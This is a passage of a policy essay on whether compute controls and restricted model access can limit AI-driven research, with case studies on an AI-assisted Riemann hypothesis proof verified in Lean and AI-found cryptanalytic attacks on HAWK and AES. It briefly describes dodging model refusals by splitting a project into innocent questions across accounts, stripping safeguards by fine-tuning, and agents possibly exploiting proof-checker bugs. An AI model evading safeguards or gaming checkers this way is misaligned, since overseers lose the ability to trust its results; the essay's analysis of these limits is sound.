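A team could use about 670 H100s for 60 hours, or 16 of them for 2,500 hours, which is about 104 days. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers. Based on the power consumption Sastry and colleagues give, the 16 chips draw about 20 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what the 20,000-chip cluster uses.

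The controls described above would hardly affect either version. Even 670 H100s amount to about 10.6 million TPP, so a data centre could rent them to a Chinese company without crossing the November threshold, provided it had no other large customers from the listed countries. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 40,000 chip-hours come to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a seventieth of the EU's training threshold, and the work is inference, which the threshold does not count.

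The estimate of 40,000 chip-hours assumes that the $100,000 price of using the model equals the cost of the chip time. The developer's prices may also cover research, staff and profit, in which case the project used fewer chip-hours. If the developer sells at a loss, the project used more.

Second, the patient team needs the model's parameters. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each with some room for the computation. But Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the attack, so nobody outside the company can load it onto rented chips. The team would have to use an open-weight model, which might be too weak to find the same result however much chip time it had. For small projects, access to a good enough model is therefore a bigger obstacle than access to chips.

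### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to limit other countries' computing power before. In the 1990s it required licences to export high-performance computers to countries that might use them for weapons. The rules set performance thresholds in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the thresholds and sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included some countries about which it had security or proliferation concerns.

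During Clinton's last year in office, the threshold rose from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS, according to The Register (2001). His administration announced an increase to 28,000 for countries like Russia and China in August 2000, then raised the level to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000, which was 95 times the level of about two years earlier.

Officials gave availability as the main reason. They believed computers at the old levels had become too common on the world market for anyone to control their export. Buyers could also connect several ordinary computers to do the work of a powerful one, a technique called clustering.

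The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, criticised both the controls and the decisions to relax them. In *Export Controls* (1998), it found that the 1996 decision rested on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them. After the change, the number of licences issued fell from 395 a year. When officials raised the levels again in July 1999, GAO could not assess their reasons because it found no clear definition of "widely available" or "uncontrollable" in law, regulation or the officials' own explanation.

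By December 2000 GAO had concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that the system did not work, because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from clustering many uncontrolled ones. GAO also called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure and recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives. Yet it also objected to the next two increases. In *Export Controls* (2001), it found that the government had not examined all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level. In *Export Controls* (2002), it again found the justification inadequate. The Commerce Department disagreed with the 2002 findings. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the State Department accepted some of them but said clustering had made limits on sales less effective.

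GAO considered the control ineffective but still objected to loosening it. GAO wanted the government to say which military uses it was trying to prevent and then find a control that could prevent them, and the government raised the threshold without doing either.

This history is a warning for compute controls, though conditions for them are better in some ways today. Many companies could build a fast computer from ordinary processors in 2000, while few can make a leading AI chip now. The November rule also deals with a version of the clustering problem by counting all the chips in linked data centres. This helps with training, which needs linked chips, but helps less with inference, because a team could rent 16 chips from each of several unconnected providers.

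Fixed thresholds for AI still go out of date, for two reasons. As developers use more compute, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models applies to more and more of them. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU's threshold tenfold for this reason. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a model that would once have crossed the threshold can later stay under it. Raising the threshold to exclude ordinary models would also exclude more of these efficient ones.

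### Refusals, vetted users and internal models

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse a customer, much as the owner of a chip can. The developer can also see what customers ask the model to do, so it can allow one kind of research and refuse another. This makes limits on model access more precise than limits on chips.

The mildest way to limit access is to have the model answer most questions but refuse some. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards depend on recognising what a request is for. A request for a theorem about prime numbers may not reveal its purpose the way a request for working code to break into a hospital's network does. A user can also divide a suspicious project into innocent-looking questions and send them from different accounts.

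Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not especially skilled. None is adequate against a capable state running its own models. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, so refusals offer little protection once the weights are public.

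In a vetted-user programme, the developer gives approved customers abilities that it withholds from everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview at first only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others found the flaws. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Since the safeguards concern those two subjects, most mathematicians probably lose little by using Fable.

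The most restrictive option is to keep a model inside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. Outsiders could read the results but could not query the model. The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported in November that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would restrict who can make a discovery but might not prevent it, because the company could still do the research. Internal use is also difficult to regulate. According to work that Ansari cites, the EU's AI Act applies to it, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out in detail what the obligations would mean for inference.

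### How long the limits last

Limits on access matter most while the restricted model can do something that no open-weight model can. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on overall benchmark scores. The gap is wider in some fields. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

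A refusal or a vetted-user programme therefore delays access to a capability by roughly three to seven months. Keeping a model internal may delay it longer. If a company holds a model for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, outsiders have waited nine months. The wait could be even longer, because rival developers cannot study or train on the answers of a model they cannot use. These estimates are based on test scores, and an open-weight model that matches the scores may still fail at a long research project.

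The second limit is cost, which is falling quickly. Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the trend continues and applies to research, a project that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $600 in two.

The same rate gives a way to convert a limit on compute into a delay. Suppose a project costs C and a team can afford only B. The team has to wait about

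12 × ln(C/B) / ln(13) months

If a control leaves the team with half the compute it needs, the wait is a little over 3 months. With a tenth, the wait is about 11 months, and with a hundredth, about 22 months.

These figures are also rough. The 13-fold rate applies to scores that some model has already reached, so it can't be used to predict when a model will first be able to do something new. It also varies between tasks. The cost of scoring 75% on one PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. Part of the fall may come from better chips, and if so, a team that can get only old chips would benefit less.

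For a restricted model, the two limits overlap. Suppose the model makes a discovery for $100,000, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears six and a half months later. With costs falling 13-fold a year, people who had been refused access to the first model could then make the same discovery for about $25,000.

Controls on training could lengthen this period. In November 2026 *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to advanced chips. The November rule might therefore give closed models a longer lead. But American and European companies also release open-weight models, and the rule does not restrict them. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models.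 Even if every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, the overall gap would at first grow only from three months to about six.

This delay is most valuable to someone who can use it to prepare, such as a software company that, with six months' warning, can repair a flaw before attackers find it. Six months achieves very little if the aim is to prevent a mathematical result from ever being known.

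### Who decides

Restricting access to models gives private companies power over who can research what. Anthropic decides which organisations qualify for Mythos, and a researcher without a suitable employer may have no way to apply. The company also does its own research, including on cryptography and biology, so it may be deciding whether to help a competitor. It is unelected, and rejected applicants may have nowhere to appeal.

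Giving the decision to governments raises other problems. Sastry and colleagues report the main objections to licensing large amounts of compute: it could keep new companies out, centralise power, and let the regulated firms capture the regulator. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a third arrangement, in which the communities that produce and depend on AI resources govern them together. Publicly funded computing programmes in the United States and Europe already provide some shared capacity. The proposal draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage fisheries, pastures and irrigation. In the cases that lasted, most people affected by the rules could help change them, and disputes were heard quickly and at low cost, neither of which a company's vetted-user programme has to offer.

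Defenders of vetted access can reply that somebody has to decide who may use the model while its weights are private. Publishing the weights would remove the company's power, but it would also give the model to attackers, and nobody could take it back. Shared owners would still have to choose, since Ostrom's first principle is that a community must define who may use the resource. Applicants who are refused can still do the research with a weaker model, and on current trends will have one as good as the model they were refused within months.

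This reply is fairly convincing for a security tool that a company withholds for six months. It is less convincing in a race for priority, where a few months can decide who publishes first, and least convincing for internal models, which outsiders cannot apply to use. Governments could answer part of the objection by setting the criteria and hearing appeals while companies checked applicants, as banks verify their customers under rules set by others. The companies would still know far more than the government about what their models can do, so they would considerably influence the criteria.

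## Mathematics: results that need no experiment

Mathematics doesn't depend on laboratories that could be closed, so anyone who wants to hold back a theorem has to limit computing power or access to models. How well this works depends on how a theorem comes about and what other people need before they accept it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good case study because volunteers recorded most of the checking in public.

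### From conjecture to theorem

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. Riemann conjectured that all of these other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

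A proof assistant can check a proof only if someone has written the conjecture in its language. People had done this for the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could prove it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project that added the formal statement to Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics in Lean. In ordinary notation it reads:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

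Since nobody had a proof at the time, nobody had a reason to bend the statement to fit one.

The search for the proof took about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, 2026, according to Alpöge's timeline. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it started from a result OpenAI had just announced. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) outlines the idea. An older argument, Stepanov's method, proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It uses polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, meaning they equal zero many times over at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge had chosen the general direction and credits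 Claude with this step.

The two then wrote the whole argument in Lean, in 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers analysed the code and found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools for the argument, including much established theory that Mathlib lacked.

Lean's kernel, the small program that does the actual checking, goes through a proof and confirms that every step follows from the axioms by a fixed set of rules. It makes no difference who wrote the step or why. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things a day after the release:

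1. The formal statement is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

### What people still have to confirm

The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

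That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody will prove the false version. Adding a condition that no numbers satisfy is worse, because the theorem becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of proofs in October 2026, and around 45% came with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily have concluded that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

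Long definitions make this part of the work harder. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To understand the statement, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to Xena, nobody was known to have claimed that they had carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was easier because its statement is one line long and uses definitions people had already examined.

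The checkers can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding these bugs. Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. As of *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

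Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that, if set theory is consistent, it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote most of con-leche under Breitner's supervision, so Claude's code helped to check Claude's own proof. Lean's own kernel also accepted the proof, as did nanoda, which was developed separately in a different programming language, so a flaw in con-leche alone could not have let a false proof through.

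### How much computing a check takes

Checking a proof of this size can take only minutes on a powerful computer. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes an exported version of about 62 gigabytes. The checker con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds to check it on 64 processor threads, and another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80. Compiling the original source code took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

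The memory needed to check very long proofs could have given large companies some control over which proofs are accepted. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine from Anthropic. In the Riemann case the problem did not last, because on November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines. Jay reports that it compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, which many people have at home. Rubinstein ran the short version through six checkers, and all of them accepted it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

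Nobody could restrain mathematics by withholding the proof assistant Lean either. It is free and open-source, and according to Breitner there are now 36 checkers for its proofs.

### Correct but not understood

No one has yet written a complete proof that a mathematician could read. In his announcement, Alpöge put the length of a prose version at more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that this number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

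Shorter accounts so far have gaps. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but omits the proof of an arithmetic bound it needs. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution, as 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) explains.

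This slowness probably doesn't leave time to intervene, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. Within two days, volunteers had also proved Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors, just by importing the theorem into existing Lean code. Maier reports that the combined proof passed a full check.

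### What computing power can still limit

For now, the cost of computing limits who can attempt the hardest problems. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid flows always stay smooth. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Few universities could spend that much on one theorem.

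Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how much computing went into the Riemann proof. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that it took at least 1,000 times as much as its author used on a smaller problem, which cost $1,300 in subscriptions and extra usage. That would come to at least $1.3 million. But the guess relies partly on the 250,000 pages, and subscription prices are a poor guide to what computing costs the company that owns the model.

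Suppose that a proof costs $1 million today and that its cost falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for reaching a fixed benchmark score. After t years the cost is

$1,000,000 / 13ᵗ

This gives about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three. If this trend continues, a limit that only a large company can get around today would stop almost nobody by the end of 2029.

The trend may not hold for open problems, because it covers only scores that some model has already reached. With an open problem, nobody knows in advance what the proof requires, or even whether the conjecture is true. A model with a lower price per attempt can also have a higher expected cost per proof. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the expected cost of a proof is c/p. A strong model that charges $500,000 per attempt and succeeds half the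 time has an expected cost of $1 million. A weaker model that charges a thirteenth as much, about $38,500, and succeeds 1% of the time has an expected cost of $3.85 million. If the weaker model can never find the idea the proof needs, it will fail on any budget.

Costs could also fall faster than the benchmarks suggest, because each published proof gives the next search a better starting point. Alpöge's search started from OpenAI's work, and the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis now contains theory that later projects can reuse. The 13-fold rate is therefore a rough guide at best and could be too high or too low.

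Many less famous problems need much less human effort. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The resulting 722 manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A single prompt can start a long computation, so the results may have taken a lot of computing, but somebody could ask for thousands of them without putting much thought into any one.

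Limits on compute or model access also don't stop the owners of the best models, and there is more than one owner. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that the two companies' models independently disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a major conjecture in computer science, in October. If either company had held back, the result would still have appeared. The Navier–Stokes announcement also had competition. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress made with Alpöge on a related programme, and was holding back one result until Lean had finished checking it.

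### Laboratories, data and journals

No one can control mathematical research by restricting access to laboratories or datasets. Its only raw material is the published literature, which exists in too many copies for anyone to withdraw.

Journals and preprint servers partly control what mathematicians notice. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions across all fields had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. Submissions rose again in October to 42,152, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The cap may still have slowed the rise,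 but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

A single submitter with 722 manuscripts would need about 30 years to post them under the cap. OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Alpöge put the Riemann proof on a personal website. A cap on submissions protects moderators, and perhaps readers, from overwork. It also limits the attention a result gets. That matters to a young mathematician who needs a career, but hardly matters to a company that can get its theorems into the newspapers.

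### A result short enough to post

Once a short result is public, nobody can withdraw it. The Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry, is the clearest recent example. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, with each output computed by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it scales volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

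In the summer of 2026, Alpöge reported that Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check the counterexample by multiplying out the determinant to see that it is constant, then confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

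Until someone found the counterexample, the difficulty of finding it kept it secret better than any law could have. TechSpot reports that Alpöge's post attracted 40 million views, and anyone who saw it could have copied the polynomials. Someone trying to withdraw the result would have to find every copy, because a reader who had kept one could restore it without a computing budget or special model.

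Long proofs are not much harder to distribute than short ones. Sutherland's compressed copy of the Riemann proof is 7.7 gigabytes, about the size of a long high-definition film, and anyone could download it on the day of the announcement.

### Would anyone need to restrain mathematics?

Most theorems endanger nobody. The usual worry is that some may later have uses their discoverers did not expect. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a recent example.

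The hypothesis concerns logical formulas with n variables, each of which can be true or false. A computer can check whether any combination makes the formula true by trying all 2ⁿ of them. Computer scientists have much faster methods for many formulas, but most believed that in the worst case the time must still grow like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. They used this belief to argue that many other problems are hard. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

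The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its faster version tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. A regulator looking for dangerous mathematics would therefore have had good reason to let this result through.

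Less than four weeks later, it had a use in cryptography. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a paper written largely by ChatGPT under the cryptographer Nigel Smart's prompting, used OpenAI's theorem to derive an attack on certain lattice problems. Lattice schemes hide a secret in a many-dimensional grid of points and are the leading kind of post-quantum cryptography. The attack rewrites the search for the secret as a network of logical constraints of size N, and its running time is

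2 to the power O(N / √log N)

The O notation here omits a constant factor. The saving in the exponent comes from √log N, which grows slowly. If N rises from a thousand to a million, √log₂ N rises only from about 3.2 to 4.5. Smart's paper does not present this as a practical attack, because OpenAI's algorithm starts to help only at astronomically large sizes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes such attacks as slightly subexponential and separate from Anthropic's own lattice results.

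A theorem about logic led to work on breaking ciphers within a month, although this attack makes nobody's encrypted data less safe. The connection is clear in hindsight, since a logical formula can encode the search for a secret key. But formulas can also encode many other kinds of problems, such as scheduling and circuit design. A regulator who stopped every result with a possible link to cryptography would have to stop much of theoretical computer science, along with the work that shows which ciphers are safe.

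Regulators would also have little warning. As recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in the 2040s. A week before the proof, they expected a solution around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters do not update their forecasts often, though few people seem to have expected a solution in 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting advanced AI development, sees danger in the methods behind the Riemann proof. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that they should carry over to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. The uranium would not yet be bomb material, but it would be evidence of a process that could go further.

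Mathematics may overstate how well AI can do other research, because a proof checker can judge an attempt in minutes, while an experiment in AI research can take weeks on expensive chips and still give a noisy answer. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the danger comes from the model that found the proof, so forbidding people to work on prime numbers would not reduce it. The uranium comparison also fits a model better than a theorem, because a company can restrict access to a model's weights, at least until someone steals them or builds an equally capable model, but can't restrict access to a proof it has already published.

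## Cryptanalysis: when the finding itself can do harm

Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break ciphers, needs no laboratory, just as mathematics needs none. Most theorems harm nobody when they appear, but a method for breaking a cipher can do harm at once if a bank or a hospital relies on that cipher. Its discoverer can't take the method back, just as Alpöge couldn't take back the Jacobian counterexample. However, somebody has to run the method against a real key before it hurts anyone, and that sometimes takes far more hardware than finding the method did.

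### Counting the cost of an attack

An attack is a procedure that does something a scheme is supposed to prevent, such as recovering a secret key, reading an encrypted message or forging a signature. One attack, trying every possible key, always works eventually. AES-128, a version of the Advanced Encryption Standard that protects data almost everywhere, has 128-bit keys, so there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Cryptographers are interested in any procedure that needs fewer operations than the designers promised, even if nobody could ever carry it out. Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they have an infamously low bar for calling a standard broken.

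Cryptanalysts measure the work an attack takes by its number of operations, usually written as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work. At a billion operations a second, 2⁴⁰ operations take about 18 minutes and 2⁶⁴ take about 585 years. A million such machines would finish 2⁶⁴ operations in about five hours, but would still need about 10¹⁶ years for 2¹²⁸.

An attacker has to take three steps, each needing different resources. Finding the attack takes a person or model able to reason about the scheme, published papers, and some computing for experiments. Verifying it takes either a test run or a lot of expert attention. Running it against a real key takes all the computation the attack requires, and often data that only the victim can supply.

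### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Such schemes let people check who sent a message. Its designers entered it in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round, and HAWK was the only one based on lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026).

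HAWK disguises a highly structured lattice, a grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, with a secret transformation (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*). An attacker sees the disguised lattice and has to work out how it maps onto the original.

Two Dutch cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that if an attacker could find an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice, beyond the obvious ones, recovering the key would reduce to a search in a lattice of about half the dimension. Such a symmetry, called an automorphism, leaves the lattice looking the same, just as a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn. The work of the search grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension would remove a large part of the exponent. Van Gent and Pulles did not know whether anyone could find the extra symmetry,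 and they said at the time that their work did not affect HAWK.

Claude Mythos Preview found the attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a team of AI agents with mathematical software and access to the published literature. Two agents took up the crucial idea. One rejected it too early, the other worked out how to exploit it, and they exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack worked. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

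For HAWK-256, the smallest size, the expected cost of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The improvement is a factor of

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ = 67,108,864

or about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, 585 years become less than five minutes. The real program takes a few hours, presumably because each operation in the estimate takes many steps on a processor.

HAWK's designers had published HAWK-256 only as a challenge for people to attack. The sizes they meant for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, are weaker than they had thought but still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK at any size. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove the efficiency that had made HAWK attractive, so the designers withdrew it from the competition.

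It is hard to say how long the attack would have taken without AI. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applies known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Leiden University also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. But that person's search was easier if they already knew an attack existed, since the harder part, according to Ducas, is finding the right direction. Keeping the model away from HAWK might have delayed the attack by days or by years, but van Gent's remark suggests the delay would have been closer to days.

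### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result concerns AES-128, which scrambles each block of data in ten rounds of the same operation. Cryptanalysts study weakened versions with fewer rounds to see how close their techniques come to breaking the full cipher. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on the seven-round version.

The attack is a type known as meet-in-the-middle. The attacker computes many intermediate results in advance, stores them in an enormous table, and then looks for matches, which saves time but uses more memory. In earlier versions, one stage had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one look-up can replace 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings to compensate. Overall, the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending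 on how one measures the running time.

That lowers the exponent by 8 to 10, compared with 26 for HAWK-256. The attack is still infeasible in practice. Green says it takes 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, and the attacker must also get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same key. A machine that encrypted a trillion messages a second would need more than a trillion years to produce them.

Humans contributed even less to the search than they had with HAWK. Claude at first reported that there was nothing to find, because AES is the most studied cipher of its type. An Anthropic researcher replied that models tend to give up on problems they think impossible and need a lot of prompting. Once the target was seven rounds, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, all of them in effect telling Claude to keep looking for something hard. The main idea came three days later.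 By the time Claude had refined the attack, it had written about one billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text.

Two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that the attack was correct. They were not cryptographers, and they spent much of those several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to follow the argument.

### Why an attack that runs is easier to check

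A sceptic can check the HAWK attack without understanding the mathematics of automorphisms. They can generate a fresh key, give the program only the public half and wait a few hours to see whether it returns the secret half. Nobody could guess the secret half by luck, so even one success is strong evidence that the attack works.

Nobody can do this with the AES attack, because nobody can perform 2⁸⁹ operations. Someone has to read the argument and confirm that the fingerprint is the same for all 256 values, that false matches are as rare as the analysis assumes, and that the count of operations leaves nothing out. If the analysis underestimated the computation needed for each look-up by a factor of a few hundred, there would be no improvement. Green is not sure how much of the speedup would remain if someone worked out every detail.

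A third result concerns the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA), a cipher for devices with little power. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ work. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages, at most about 17 gigabytes, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic's researchers had not yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover than others, but they were much more confident in this attack than they would have been in one that existed only on paper, because they could pick a random key and watch the program find it.

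*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes a method built around this difference. AI agents propose large numbers of attacks, almost none of which survive an exact test, and an agent's claim never counts as evidence. Eight published constructions failed to deliver what their designers had claimed. For one signature scheme, the agents produced two readable messages of equal length that its hash function maps to the same short digest, which anyone can confirm by hashing both. In another case, an electronic voting protocol did not let voters under pressure hide how they had voted. Olejnik and Naskrecki say that deciding which candidates are real takes the most effort.

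The need for expert checking gives the public little protection, because the attacks that take experts a month to check are mostly ones that nobody could use. A criminal needs an attack that runs, and software can test thousands of those without an expert.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, written with an internal Claude model. One describes a new attack on the kind of lattices used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the NIST standards for agreeing on keys and for digital signatures. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company.

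These standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularities make the schemes faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks until now have essentially ignored this structure and treated the lattices as if they were generic. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the structure, but only a quantum computer could run it. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than an exponential. A simple example is n raised to the power log₂ n:

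| Size n | Polynomial, n³ | Quasi-polynomial, n to the power log₂ n | Exponential, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

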